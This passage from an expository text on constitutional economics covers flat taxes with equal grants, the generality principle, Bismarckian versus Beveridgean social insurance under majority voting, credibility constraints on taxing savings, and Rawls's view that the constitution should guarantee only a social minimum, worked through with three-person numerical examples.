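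Finally, the fairest rules may not involve transfers. A basketball league that wanted to reduce the advantage of tall players could raise the basket by five feet or give taller players fewer points per goal. Brennan and Buchanan doubt that adjusting the points would be fairer than raising the basket. In an economy, opening a well-paid trade that keeps newcomers out might help the person who earns 20 more than a grant would, and without an excess burden. Brennan and Buchanan leave this possibility open and do not analyse any particular rule of this kind.

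The outcome also depends on what the constitution fixes. If it fixes the tax rate at 30 per cent and the lowest earner's income then falls to 5, he ends up with 17.5. That is more than the 16.6 he would get from the majority, but well below the 21.4 that people behind a veil with ε = 1 would now want for him. If it instead fixes the grant at its original 15.3, the tax rate must rise to 33 per cent to pay for it, and he ends up with 18.6. To give him 21.4, the constitution would have to set the rate by a formula instead of a fixed number.

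### The generality principle

Equal tax rates and equal grants both follow from the generality principle, which requires governments to treat everyone alike. Buchanan and Congleton (1998) apply this principle to the welfare state in *Generality and redistribution*. They admit that, taken narrowly, it cannot apply to transfers, because a transfer always makes some people net payers and others net recipients. But some transfers are more general than others, and Buchanan and Congleton look for the spending equivalent of a flat tax. An equal grant to every citizen is the obvious candidate.

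Buchanan and Congleton argue partly from fairness but mainly from political efficiency. They expect even the current winners to gain from a rule that stops majorities from singling out a minority, because nobody wins permanently without one. In the three-person economy, this is true if the alternative is a tax on the minority alone, because all three people average more with equal grants and a rate of one third. It is not true if the alternative is a uniform tax whose revenue goes to the majority. The lowest earner would then average 2.6 less under equal grants, although with ε = 1 he would value that steadier income almost as highly as the larger one.

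Buchanan later proposed adding the principle to the US Constitution in *Three Amendments* (2005), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He credited the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had told him in 1978 that the Constitution should forbid all discriminatory coercion. Buchanan thought such an amendment could support a single tax rate on all income, without exemptions, deductions or credits. Cash transfers would have to be equal payments to all citizens, and programmes for people in a particular industry, occupation, place or ethnic group would be forbidden. The amendment would not limit the size of government, because voters could still choose a high rate and a large grant.

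A tax can treat everyone alike without having a flat rate. A law that exempts the first 40 of income and taxes the rest at 50 per cent applies the same schedule to everybody, but in the three-person economy only the highest earner would pay. If a quarter of the revenue is lost and the government divides the remaining 30 equally, the three people end up with 30, 50 and 90. The total and the lowest earner's income are the same as under a flat rate of one third, but the middle earner has 6.7 more at the highest earner's expense. A majority that can set tax brackets can therefore still choose who pays. This is an efficiency argument for a flat rate, but it does not show that a flat rate is fairer.

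Equal grants are also an expensive way to help the poor. Raising the lowest earner from 20 to 30 takes a flat tax of one third and wastes 10. If he alone received the revenue, a rate of 6.5 per cent would be enough, and only 0.4 would be lost. The example overstates the difference because it ignores that people who lose a grant when they earn more have less reason to work. Even so, using equal grants to keep majorities from deciding who deserves help is expensive.

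Buchanan was willing to relax the generality principle. He counted old-age pensions as general because everyone grows old and nobody can change their age to qualify. For aid to blind, deaf and disabled people, he saw no firm line and would have weighed the departure from generality against the general interest in helping them. This exception is large, because being unable to work and needing expensive care is what people behind a veil would most want to insure against.

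The economist William Niskanen, who shared Buchanan's aims, objected in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Buchanan* (2005) that it was unclear how to word such an amendment without causing continual controversy, and that it did not appear to have broad support. In another Cato Unbound reply, the judge Alex Kozinski expected endless litigation and thought that a country willing to ratify Buchanan's amendments would not need them. Brennan and Buchanan had offered a partial answer to the problem of support in the last chapter of their book, suggesting that more people might accept a rule that takes effect only after a long delay, because they would be less certain how it would affect them.

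### Selfish voters and market incomes

All these results assume that people vote for whatever gives them the most money. Brennan and Buchanan concede in a footnote that this is open to question, and say they adopt it because it is conventional and convenient. In *The Myth of Interest* (Cato Unbound, 2008), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that explaining politics by interest is either false or empty. It is false if interest means personal gain, because people plainly have other motives too, and empty if interest covers everything they care about, including feeling good about themselves, because then no vote could count against the explanation. The voters in the three-person community are assumed to care only about their own real incomes, which is not an empty assumption but may well be a false one.

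A moderate concern for the poor is enough to remove the perverse response to poverty. Suppose that the middle earner values each unit the lowest earner gains at a fraction *w* of a unit of his own. His preferred rate becomes

*t* = 1 − (40 + *w* · *y*ₗ) / (*ȳ* · (1 + *w*)),

where *y*ₗ is the lowest earner's income before tax and *ȳ* is the mean. If *w* is one quarter, he wants a rate of 40 per cent whether the lowest earner has 20 or 5. If *w* is one half, the rate he wants rises from 44 to 48 per cent when the lowest earner becomes poorer. A quarter may seem a lot to expect of people who give little to charity, but voting generously is much cheaper than giving. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter can support a higher tax with almost no chance that his own vote will cost him anything.

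Concern for others does less to prevent cycling. Someone who values other people's income a quarter as much as his own still gains by taking a unit of income from the minority.

Brennan and Buchanan argue that the assumptions suited to comparing rules may differ from those suited to predicting results. This is reasonable, because a rule that helps the poor only while the middle earner is generous gives them little security. Their argument justifies designing a constitution with selfish voters in mind, but it is not evidence that actual majorities are selfish or neglect the poor.

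Voters may also misjudge what a tax costs them. Eusepi argues that present welfare states depend on such mistakes and that officials encourage them. For example, when central government pays part of the cost of a local service, local voters see a low average price and may mistake it for the cost of an additional unit. If the middle earner believed that each point of tax cost him 0.3 instead of 0.4, he would vote for a rate of 50 per cent. Eusepi also wants the constitution to settle welfare provision, but because voters underestimate its cost rather than because they know their own interests too well.

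Describing a majority as taking income from a minority implies that the minority owned it, which other critics question. Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue in *The Myth of Ownership* that laws, including tax laws, create property rights, so income before tax has no moral significance of its own. They would judge the whole framework of economic institutions by how it works and what it produces, rather than judge a tax's fairness by what it does to market incomes.

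This is a serious objection to the claim that a flat tax treats people equally. If the highest earner has no prior claim to 120, it is hard to see why taking the same percentage from everyone is fairer than applying the same brackets to everyone. The objection has less force against the constitutional grant, because Brennan and Buchanan also treat the tax and the grant as part of what defines property. They compare rules by the resulting incomes, which is close to what Murphy and Nagel recommend.

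The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, in *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, attacks a different baseline. Buchanan and Congleton hold that a constitution is acceptable only if nobody expects to be worse off under it than with no collective action. De Jasay argues that life without collective action would be so miserable that people would accept almost any terms to escape it. Suppose each person in the three-person economy would have 10 without collective action. Tax rates of zero, one third and two thirds with equal grants would all pass the test, and so would a uniform tax whose revenue went to the majority, so the test cannot single out equal grants. The efficiency argument does not have this problem, because it compares incomes under one rule directly with incomes under another.

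De Jasay also disputes Buchanan and Congleton's argument for needing a state. They use David Hume's story of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. They argue that each neighbour does better by leaving the digging to the others, so someone must force them all to dig. De Jasay answers that neighbours who will deal with one another for years can keep their promises without being forced. If they could not, they could not make the contract that sets up the state either. The same reasoning weakens the prediction of endless cycling. Parties that expect to take turns in power have some reason not to strip each other's supporters of everything, and real tax laws change far more slowly than the model of unrestricted majorities implies.

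## Choosing a constitutional rule when the tax rate will be voted on later

People who agree to insure one another against low incomes have to keep the agreement after they learn who has been lucky. In the three-person economy, people with ε = 1 choosing behind a veil would set a tax rate of 30 per cent, but once they know their incomes, a majority will vote for 33⅓ per cent unless something prevents it. Economists call this a commitment problem because the plan people think best in advance is not the one they would choose later.

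Voters have another reason to be tempted by a higher tax once people have done work they cannot undo. Suppose a student trains for eight years as a dentist because she expects to keep 70 per cent of her earnings. Once she has qualified, a higher tax cannot reverse her training, so voters may think they would lose little by raising it. But if students expect voters to reason this way, fewer will train.

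*The Dynamics of Government* (Hassler, Krusell and colleagues, 2002) models a society of entrepreneurs, whose success depends on their effort when young, and workers, whose success depends on luck. Each period, voters decide how much to transfer from successful to unsuccessful people, but they cannot bind later voters. They tend to redistribute more than a planner who could commit to future taxes, partly because they cannot make that commitment and partly because future generations bear some of the cost but cannot yet vote.

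A constitution could fix the tax rate, but then the rate would not respond when incomes change. It could instead require everyone's consent to any revision. Aghion and Bolton (2003), in *Incomplete Social Contracts*, show why people behind a veil of ignorance might not want unanimity. Suppose a reform would give two people 50 each and cost the third 40. Under unanimity the winners must compensate the loser, and if a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer, that costs them 53.3. Under majority rule the reform passes without compensation, and the three people together are 13.3 better off than under unanimity. A person who does not know which of the three she will be, and is not too averse to risk, prefers majority rule.

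A constitution can also fix one part of a scheme and leave the rest to later voters. The drafters then have to predict how each version of the fixed part would affect the vote.

### The benefit formula and the later vote

Casamatta, Cremer and Pestieau (1997), in *On the political sustainability of redistributive social insurance systems*, work this out for insurance against losing one's income. Society consists of three equally large groups, which earn different amounts. Everyone has an even chance of being able to work and an even chance of having no earnings at all, as after a disabling accident. A proportional tax on earnings pays for the benefits. Someone who normally earns *w* receives

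*b* = *t* · [(1 − α) · *w̄* + α · *w*]

when out of work, where *t* is the tax rate and *w̄* is mean earnings. If α is 0, everyone gets the same benefit. If α is 1, each person's benefit is proportional to what he or she pays in, and the scheme does not redistribute between rich and poor. Casamatta and colleagues call α the Bismarckian factor, after the German chancellor whose social insurance of the 1880s tied benefits to earnings. They call a scheme with equal benefits Beveridgean, after William Beveridge, who proposed one for Britain in 1942.

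The decisions come in two stages:

1. Behind a veil of ignorance, drafters fix α in the constitution. They maximize either the utility of the worst-off group (the Rawlsian criterion) or average utility (the utilitarian one). They also decide whether to allow private insurance.
2. People learn what they earn, though not whether they will lose it, and a majority picks the tax rate.

The drafters reason backwards, so the vote comes first. Let *B* stand for the expression in square brackets above. A voter consumes *c* = (1 − *t*)*w* in work and *b* = *tB* out of work. For each unit by which the tax rate rises, he loses *w* in work and gains *B* out of work. His best rate is the one at which the loss and the gain matter equally to him:

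*w* · *u*′(*c*) = *B* · *u*′(*b*).

Here *u*′ is what one more unit of consumption adds to his utility. If α is 1, *B* equals *w*, so he wants the same consumption in and out of work. Everyone then votes for a rate of one half.

The numerical examples use the utility function *u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−*x*), for which *u*′(*x*) is *e*^(−*x*). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = (*w* + ln(*B*/*w*)) / (*w* + *B*).

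Suppose the three groups earn 5, 6 and 15. Mean earnings are 8.67, which is also *B* for everyone when benefits are equal. The group earning 6 wants a tax rate of (6 + 0.368) / 14.67, or 0.434. The table gives the rates all three groups want under equal benefits, and the rates they would want if they earned 5, 14 and 15.

| Earnings | Lowest earner | Middle earner | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|
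| 5, 6, 15 | 40.6% | 43.4% | 61.1% |
| 5, 14, 15 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 55.9% |

The middle earner's preferred rate lies between the other two in both rows. Preferences are single-peaked, so it wins.

Higher earners want higher taxes here, whereas under a tax-and-grant scheme they want lower ones. In the first row, the earner of 15 gets back 0.58 in benefits for each unit he pays, compared with 1.73 for the earner of 5. He still wants the highest rate, because the benefit is all he will have to live on if he cannot work. The earner of 5 gets back so much for each unit she pays that a lower rate gives her all the cover she wants.

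### When drafters accept less redistribution

If the drafters could also fix the tax rate, they would choose equal benefits under either criterion, but equal benefits may not be best when later voters set the rate.

With earnings of 5, 6 and 15, the Rawlsian drafters still choose α = 0. A higher α would reduce the lowest earner's benefit for any given tax. It would also give the middle earner worse terms, so he would vote for a higher rate to get the cover he wants, and the voted rate is already higher than the lowest earner wants. The utilitarian drafters choose α = 0.021, which raises the voted rate to 0.435, because the highest earner gains more from a slightly higher tax than the lowest earner loses. The highest earner's consumption falls from 8.5 to 3.8 when he loses his income.

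Earnings of 5, 14 and 15 give a different result. With equal benefits, the majority sets a tax rate of 54.4 per cent, which is far too high for the lowest earner. She consumes 2.28 when she works and 6.17 when she does not. The Rawlsian drafters therefore choose α = 0.261. This gives the middle earner better terms, so he votes for a slightly lower rate, 53.2 per cent. The lowest earner's consumption in work rises to 2.34, and her benefit falls to 5.15. She gains overall because she has much less to live on when she works than when she does not.

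But the gain is tiny. Under equal benefits, her prospects are worth as much to her as a steady income of 2.95, whether or not she is working. Raising α to 0.261 increases this figure to 2.97. If the constitution could set the tax at the rate she wants, the figure would be 3.55. Adjusting the benefit formula therefore recovers only 0.02 of the 0.60 she loses when the tax is set by vote.

The utilitarian drafters choose α = 0.31. This is close to the Rawlsian choice because the utility function levels off very quickly, and the lowest earner accounts for about 95 per cent of the total they are trying to improve.

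Casamatta and colleagues describe the main lesson as accepting less redistribution to secure political support for adequate cover. That description fits this example poorly, because the majority already wants more cover than is best for the lowest earner, and a higher α restrains the majority. It fits much better when people can also buy private insurance.

### Private insurance and the median voter

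Private insurance in the model pays out ρ, which is less than 1, for each unit a person contributes. Casamatta and colleagues assume that it is more expensive than public insurance on average because many competing companies each need their own administration and advertising. People can use it to top up their public benefit, but they still have to pay the tax.

A voter compares ρ with *B*/*w*, the amount he gets from the public scheme for each unit he pays. With earnings of 5, 6 and 15, equal benefits and ρ = 0.9, the earner of 15 prefers private insurance and now votes for no tax. The earners of 5 and 6 still want rates of 40.6 and 43.4 per cent respectively, so the lowest earner becomes the median voter and her rate wins. She never buys private insurance, but she is slightly better off than when the constitution banned it.

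In this example she gains because the majority had wanted more cover than she did. For any given α, private insurance never raises the tax rate the majority chooses. It can also end the public scheme. With earnings of 5, 14 and 15 and equal benefits, the two higher-earning groups do better with a private policy, so they vote the tax down to zero. The lowest earner then has to buy private insurance too, on much worse terms than the public scheme gave her.

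The drafters can prevent this by making the public scheme attractive enough to the middle earner. He is indifferent between the two kinds of insurance when

α = (ρ*w* − *w̄*) / (*w* − *w̄*),

which is 0.475 when he earns 14 and ρ is 0.9. At that point he votes for public insurance, and the highest earner still votes for none. The lowest earner is again the median voter and gets the rate she wants, 41.3 per cent. Here the drafters really do give up some redistribution to keep the scheme alive.

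The table shows how each arrangement affects the lowest earner when the groups earn 5, 14 and 15. The last column gives the steady income that would be as good for her as her prospects under that arrangement.

| Arrangement | α | Tax rate | In work | Out of work | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution sets the tax at her preferred rate | 0 | 35.6% | 3.22 | 4.04 | 3.55 |
| Vote, private insurance banned, equal benefits | 0 | 54.4% | 2.28 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
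| Vote, private insurance banned, Rawlsian α | 0.261 | 53.2% | 2.34 | 5.15 | 2.97 |
| Vote, private return of 0.9, equal benefits | 0 | 0 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.37 |
| Vote, private return of 0.9, Rawlsian α | 0.475 | 41.3% | 2.93 | 3.44 | 3.16 |
| Vote, private return of 0.95, Rawlsian α | 0.737 | 45.3% | 2.73 | 3.02 | 2.87 |

In the last two rows, better private insurance makes the lowest earner worse off. When the return on private insurance rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the middle earner is harder to keep in the public scheme, and the drafters have to raise α to 0.737. The lowest earner's return from public insurance then falls from 1.67 to 1.33 for each unit she pays. She is better off with private insurance allowed at a return of 0.9 but banned at 0.95, and the switch comes at about 0.93. Average utility follows the same pattern, so the utilitarian drafters would also allow private insurance at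 0.9 and ban it at 0.95. More efficient private insurance could never do harm if the constitution could fix the tax rate itself.

The Rawlsian solution leaves no margin for error, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to last. Suppose the drafters set α at 0.475 and insurers later improve their return from 0.9 to 0.91. The middle earner then prefers a private policy, the majority abolishes the public scheme, and the lowest earner's steady income falls from 3.16 to 2.38. Drafters who could not forecast the insurance market decades ahead would want a higher α than the model recommends, or a ban on private insurance.

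### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The published version, *Political sustainability and the design of social insurance* (Casamatta, Cremer and Pestieau, 2000), keeps the working paper's three main results: some redistribution may be worth giving up for political support, private insurance can help poor people who do not buy it, and more efficient private insurance can strengthen the case for banning it. The published abstract presents these as results about how large and how redistributive social insurance is. It no longer mentions the veil of ignorance or the Rawlsian and utilitarian criteria, which are prominent in the working paper's abstract. The change of emphasis is reasonable because the results concern how a benefit formula affects later votes. They apply to anyone who can fix the formula and wants to help the poor, whether or not that person is behind a veil of ignorance.

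All three results hold only for some incomes and preferences. The benefit formula matters in the way described only if people are quite averse to risk. With logarithmic utility, everybody wants a tax rate of one half whatever α is, so when private insurance is banned the drafters cannot influence the vote and have no reason to depart from equal benefits. With square-root utility, higher earners want lower taxes, and equal benefits are best for the lowest earner in both numerical examples. Casamatta and colleagues assume more risk aversion than logarithmic utility implies and regard this as realistic. Their examples assume much more, with the ε used earlier equal to about 2 at the lowest earner's consumption in work and more than 6 at the consumption in work of the person who earns 14.

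In the most striking examples, the median earner must also earn more than the mean, the reverse of the usual pattern. Casamatta and colleagues give two reasons to take this case seriously: turnout among the poor is low, and people with higher earnings may be less likely to lose them. A civil servant who earns slightly less than average but is almost certain to keep the job will pay more into an equal-benefit scheme than he can expect to draw from it, so he may vote like someone with above-average earnings.

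Tying benefits to earnings can win votes for insurance, but it cannot make a pure transfer attractive to the people who pay for it, so later voters must also still face some risk. In the three-person economy of the earlier sections, they face none. If the constitution there tied half of each person's grant to earnings, the middle earner would vote for a tax rate of 20 per cent instead of one third. The lowest earner would end up with 23.2 instead of 30, because the tax would be lower and she would receive a smaller share of the revenue.

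The model also leaves out any effect of taxes on how much people work. Including it would probably strengthen the case for a positive α, because a worker whose contributions raise his own benefit has less reason to cut his hours than one who gets the same benefit regardless.

The assumption that the majority cannot change α is equally important. Conde-Ruiz and Profeta (2003), in *What Social Security*, let people vote on both the pension formula and the size of the pension, one issue at a time. They also assume that richer people earn higher returns on private savings. When inequality is high, low and high earners together support a small scheme with fairly equal pensions. The low earners like the redistribution, and the high earners like paying less tax and investing the difference. When inequality is low, the middle earners get a large earnings-related scheme. So a voter may support an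 equal-benefit formula because it will keep the scheme small, a motive that nobody behind a veil would have.

Conde-Ruiz and Profeta similarly find, in European data from 1993 to 1996, that countries with more redistributive pensions tend to spend less on them. Their index of redistribution measures how much larger pensions are, relative to previous earnings, for low earners than for high earners. It is 0.55 for the United Kingdom, 0.17 for Italy and 0.14 for Spain. The samples are small, with only 15 retired people for Finland. But Bourlés and López-Cantor (2024), in *Pension's Resource-Time Trade-off*, find the same negative relationship in OECD data from 2014 to 2022.

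The relationship fits the idea that generous schemes need middle-class support, but it does not show that anyone chose a formula for that reason. Bourlés and López-Cantor offer another explanation. A 20 per cent tax with half the revenue going into equal pensions redistributes 10 per cent of income, and so does a 10 per cent tax with all the revenue going into equal pensions. If private savings earn the same return as public ones, people under the larger scheme can save less and consume the same amount. Voters are then indifferent between the two schemes, and countries may end up with either. This no longer holds if low earners are too poor to save, because they have no savings to cut back.

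Drafters may also concede too much to the middle class. *Social Insurance, Majority Voting and Labor Mobility* (1998), by Cremer and Pestieau, uses the same two stages but allows some people to move between countries. Countries then tend to adopt constitutions that are "too Bismarckian", with a closer link between earnings and benefits than is best. A closer link does not necessarily protect a country from tax competition.

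### Taxing savings when a later government can change the law

In the Casamatta model, people vote once. Real governments can change a tax law at every election, and the savings people have built up by then are an obvious thing to tax. *Nonlinear Capital Taxation Without Commitment* (Farhi, Sleet and colleagues, 2012) examines how to tax savings when everyone foresees this.

In the simplest version, people work in the first period and live on their savings in the second. They differ in how productive they are, which the government cannot observe directly. It has to let productive people consume more, or they would work less and pass for unproductive ones. If the government could commit to its tax law permanently, it would tax only earnings, because taxing savings would distort people's choice of when to consume without helping to redistribute.

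In the second period, however, the work is over and inequality no longer serves any purpose. A government that cares about total utility would like to seize all savings and divide them equally. Farhi and colleagues assume that such a reform uses up an amount κ per head. The original plan survives only if

average of *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*C* − κ),

where *c* is what the plan promises each person in the second period and *C* is the average of these promises. They call this the credibility constraint.

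Suppose the plan promises 20, 40 and 120 to three people with logarithmic utility. As calculated earlier, these amounts are as good on average as 45.8 for everyone. The mean is 60, so a later government will abandon the plan unless a reform costs at least 14.2 per head. A less unequal plan is easier to protect, because a lower reform cost is enough to deter later governments. If the plan promises 25, 45 and 110 instead, a cost of 10.2 per head is enough.

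The original government can make the future less unequal without weakening the incentive to work. It gives productive people more of their reward early and less later, and does the opposite for unproductive people, so everybody's lifetime utility stays the same. People prefer to spread their consumption evenly, but the loss from a small shift is very small. The government brings about this shift by taxing the savings of the rich and subsidizing those of the poor.

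The right tax on each person follows from what an extra unit of their savings does to the credibility constraint. It raises the value of the plan by that person's own marginal utility, *u*′(*c*). It also adds to what a reforming government could share out, and this effect is the same whoever does the saving. The marginal tax rate on savings, τ, therefore satisfies

τ / (1 − τ) = *k* · [*u*′(*C* − κ) − *u*′(*c*)],

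where *k* is a positive number that is the same for everyone and gets larger as the constraint becomes harder to meet. With promises of 25, 45 and 110 and a reform cost of 10.2, the marginal utilities are 0.040, 0.022 and 0.009, and the marginal utility after a reform is 0.020. The first two people get a subsidy and the third pays a tax. The rate always rises with consumption, so the tax on savings is progressive.

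Farhi and colleagues also study an economy with no end date, in which reforms have no direct cost. Concern for reputation deters governments from seizing savings there, because if one government does so, people expect later ones to do the same, and they stop working. In a numerical version based on American wages, the result depends on how much weight governments give to old people, who own the savings and differ widely in how much they have. If that weight is below 0.65, the threat of losing the public's trust is enough to prevent seizure, and savings go untaxed. With greater weight on the old, governments are more tempted to equalize old people's consumption, and the best tax becomes more progressive.

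These results depend on the later government's objective. Farhi and colleagues assume it maximizes total utility, and justify this with a model in which two candidates compete for voters who also care about ideology or personality. Some voters at every income level could vote for either candidate, so both candidates try to offer something to every income level. If the median voter decided alone, the credibility constraint would be different.

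*Capital Taxation under Political Constraints* (Scheuer and Wolitzky, 2016) changes this part of the model. In its main version, people vote only on their economic interests, and a reform fails if a large enough share of them oppose it. The reforms considered would benefit everyone with less than average savings and hurt everyone with more. To survive, the original promise must leave enough people with at least the average. The promise of 20, 40 and 120 does not survive majority rule, because two people would gain from equal division. A promise of 20, 55 and 90 does survive, because the mean is 55 and the middle person would not gain.

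The best policy therefore creates a middle class with exactly average wealth, whose members would lose just enough from reform to side with the rich against it. The government subsidizes saving for at least some of this group and taxes it for everybody else, including the poor. Scheuer and Wolitzky show that this holds whatever weight the government gives to different people, even if it cares almost exclusively about the poorest, whom it can still help through taxes on earnings. They compare the policy with that of Bismarck, who used pensions and other benefits to win the middle class over to the existing order. The drafters in the Casamatta model use α in much the same way when private insurance threatens the public scheme.

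Both models of savings taxation imply a tax on the savings of the rich, so that conclusion seems fairly safe if later voters can reopen the law. The models differ on how to treat the savings of the poor. Scheuer and Wolitzky trace the difference to an assumption by Farhi and colleagues that a given small gain in utility is equally likely to change any voter's mind. Subsidizing poor voters' savings is then an effective way to win support, because a little money adds so much to their utility. But if almost all poor people will vote for equal division whatever the government offers them, subsidizing their savings wins no support. Scheuer and Wolitzky also analyse cases in between, where the subsidy may go to the poor, the middle class or both, depending on whose votes respond most to an additional unit of savings.

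## Whether a redistributive rule belongs in the constitution or in legislation

People who want a lasting guarantee for the poor could write a tax rate, a benefit formula or only a general aim into the constitution. Rawls wanted the constitution to guarantee a basic minimum and left the rest of redistribution to the legislature. This may seem odd, since he thought everyone in the original position would already have agreed to the difference principle.

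### Rawls's four stages

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) applies the principles of justice in four stages. At each stage he lifts the veil of ignorance a little, so that people know the facts they need for the decision but not those that would let them favour themselves.

| Stage | What people decide | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice | General social theory, but nothing about their own society or themselves |
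| Constitutional convention | Powers of government and basic rights | Also their society's resources, economic development and political culture |
| Legislation | Laws and economic policies | Also the full range of general economic and social facts |
| Application to cases | How the laws apply to particular people | Everything, including their own positions |

The delegates to the convention also know what interests people are likely to have and what political tactics they will use. They need this knowledge to choose a voting procedure that tends to produce just laws, since no procedure guarantees them. Rawls has the delegates move back and forth between the second and third stages, comparing constitutions by the laws that would result. The drafters in the Casamatta model similarly predict the vote on the tax rate before fixing the benefit formula.

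Rawls's legislators still do not know their own incomes, so legislation in this scheme differs from in-period voting. In a footnote, he distinguishes his sequence from Buchanan and Tullock's theory because he wants to describe a just constitution rather than work out which one people would adopt. In the three-person economy, his legislators would set a tax rate of two thirds, while a real legislature that answered to the median voter would set one third. The four stages therefore give a reason to let people with detailed economic information set the tax rate, but they do not ensure that elected politicians will set it as Rawls's legislators would.

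Rawls admits that his test often fails to single out one law. When several laws would pass, he counts any of them as just if the legislature has properly enacted it. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, thinks that the difference principle also leaves voters considerable choice. On his reading, a society need not make the worst-off as rich as possible. It must only stay within the range where the better-off and the worst-off gain or lose together, and it may stop short of the maximum for the worst-off for reasons such as protecting the environment or limiting inequality.

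In the three-person economy, that range runs from a tax rate of two thirds to 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, the three people have 32.8, 36.8 and 52.8. Each has less than at two thirds, but the distribution still counts as just on Freeman's reading. The majority's rate of one third remains outside the range, because a higher rate would help the lowest earner at the others' expense. Freeman's reading therefore gives the legislature more freedom, but only to choose more equality than at Rawls's preferred point.

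### Why the constitution guarantees only a minimum

Rawls uses the term "constitutional essentials" for what a constitution must settle for the government's use of force to be legitimate. Most of them are basic liberties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work adds freedom of occupation, a right to travel and the social minimum that people need to exercise their liberties effectively. The difference principle demands more than this minimum, and he does not count it as an essential.

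Rawls, as quoted by Freeman, opposes putting the difference principle in the constitution because courts would then have to interpret and enforce it, and "this task is not one they can perform well". To decide whether a tax law makes the worst-off as well off as possible, a judge would have to know how the whole economy works.

The three-person economy shows how much this matters. So far, a tax rate of *t* has reduced revenue by a share *t*/2. The table adds a smaller and a larger loss, and compares the difference principle with a guaranteed income of 25.

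| Share of revenue lost | Tax rate under the difference principle | Tax rate that guarantees 25 |
|---|---|---|
| *t*/4 | 100% | 13% |
| *t*/2 | 67% | 14% |
| *t* | 33% | 17% |

Under the difference principle, economists who disagreed about the excess burden could recommend anything from a tax rate of one third to complete equality. They would hardly disagree about the tax rate needed to guarantee a minimum income of 25, and a judge could check people's incomes to see whether the state was providing it. This supports Rawls's division of labour, but only for a modest minimum. Guaranteeing 30 would take a tax rate of 28 per cent in the first row and 33 per cent in the second, and would be impossible at any tax rate in the third.

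Judges would also have to look well beyond taxes and consider corporate law, finance and much else together because, as Freeman points out, a law that does little for the poor may be acceptable if other laws make up for it. Rawls thought it might often be clear that a society was failing to meet the principle, even if nobody could say exactly what would meet it. He was willing to put the principle in a preamble without legal force, if enough people agreed on it. If the legislature adopted it as a guideline in a statute, courts could also use it to interpret that statute.

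Some people object even to a constitutional minimum. In *The Constitution, Social Rights, and Liberal Political Justification*, Michelman (2003) distinguishes three objections. The first is that judges would have to enforce the guarantee. The second is that the guarantee is meant to restrict what present majorities can do, even if judges don't enforce it. The third is that social guarantees may make a constitution less transparent than leading liberal theories of legitimacy require.

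Stating a sum of money in the constitution would largely meet the third objection, since anyone could see whether people were getting it. But the sum would need regular revision as prices and living standards changed. A guarantee of "whatever people need to exercise their liberties" would not go out of date, but courts and legislators would have to keep deciding what it meant. Setting the sum as a percentage of median income would partly avoid both problems, though it would require choosing the percentage.

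### Whether Rawls retreated from equality

When Rawls published *Political Liberalism* in 1993, several reviewers thought he had become less egalitarian. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that the difference principle now played a distinctly secondary role. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected that Rawls no longer treated it as a constitutional essential and had relegated it to the legislative stage. Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, quotes both and argues that Rawls had not become less egalitarian.

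He replies that *A Theory of Justice* is about what justice requires, whereas *Political Liberalism* is mainly about when a government may legitimately force people to obey. A government can be legitimate without being fully just. Also, the earlier book had already assigned the basic liberties to the constitutional convention and the difference principle to the legislature, so Okin was wrong to see a demotion.

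In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls gives four grounds for treating the liberties and the difference principle differently: the two have different roles in society's institutions, it is more urgent to settle the liberties, it is easier to tell whether a society respects them, and it is easier to agree on what they should be than on which principle of distribution to adopt. Estlund acknowledges that the last ground is an addition, since Rawls had earlier stressed disagreement about whether a given policy satisfies the difference principle. Estlund denies that disagreement over principles of distribution makes them all equally good, because a hard question can still have a right answer.

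Estlund is convincing about what Rawls thought justice required. But the reviewers had noticed that a legitimate tax can still fall short of what justice requires. In the three-person economy, a government that secured the liberties and a minimum of 25 could set a tax rate of 14 per cent and legitimately demand that people pay it, although on Rawls's principles the lowest earner should have 33.3.

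Redistribution can also enter the constitution indirectly. Rawls's first principle requires that political liberties have "fair value", meaning that rich and poor citizens with similar talent and motivation have roughly equal chances of influencing politics. Estlund notes that this may require at least as much economic equality as the difference principle does. If money buys as much influence as Huber and colleagues suggest, the requirement would be very demanding. But Estlund does not think a government needs to meet it to be legitimate. A judge enforcing it would also face the difficult economic questions that Rawls wanted to keep out of court.

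### What entrenchment protects

Entrenching a rule in the constitution makes it harder to change than ordinary legislation. This can be valuable for reasons unrelated to Rawls. The simplest is that people can plan around a rule they expect to last.

A stable tax rate also wastes less than a fluctuating one with the same average, because the loss grows with the square of the rate. If power in the three-person economy alternated equally between a party that set no tax and a party that set a rate of 60 per cent, the excess burden would average 16.2. Entrenching a rate of 30 per cent would reduce it to 8.1. The gain would be much smaller in a country whose parties already set similar taxes.

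Entrenchment can also protect people who would regularly lose votes. When two of three people would vote to tax the highest earner heavily, a cap on the tax rate protects him. But if the three earn 20, 60 and 100, the majority wants no tax, and a guaranteed grant would protect the lowest earner. The need to protect minorities is therefore not an argument for either more or less redistribution. People choosing behind a veil of ignorance might want both a cap and a guaranteed grant, while drafters who know their own positions will tend to protect whichever minority they belong to.

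When the constitution sets the tax rate, parties have less reason to fight over it at every election, which was part of the case for the constitutional grant that Brennan and Buchanan describe. Some of the fighting will move to the courts and to campaigns for amendments. These fights may well be less frequent, but the stakes are higher because a win can last a long time.

### Equal votes and later generations

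The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people who take rights seriously will still disagree about what rights there are, and should settle the matter by voting. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his reason, which is that majority decision respects persons by giving equal weight to each person's view. Supermajority rules weight votes unequally. If a tax increase needs two thirds of the votes, 34 opponents out of 100 can stop 66 supporters, so each opponent's vote counts almost twice as much as a supporter's.

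In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) asks whether judges should have the authority to strike down laws that they think violate people's rights. At least where democratic institutions work reasonably well, he doubts that courts reach better decisions than legislatures, and he argues separately that letting courts have the last word is unfair to citizens. Judges on a divided court also decide by majority vote, so judicial review restricts voting to a handful of people.

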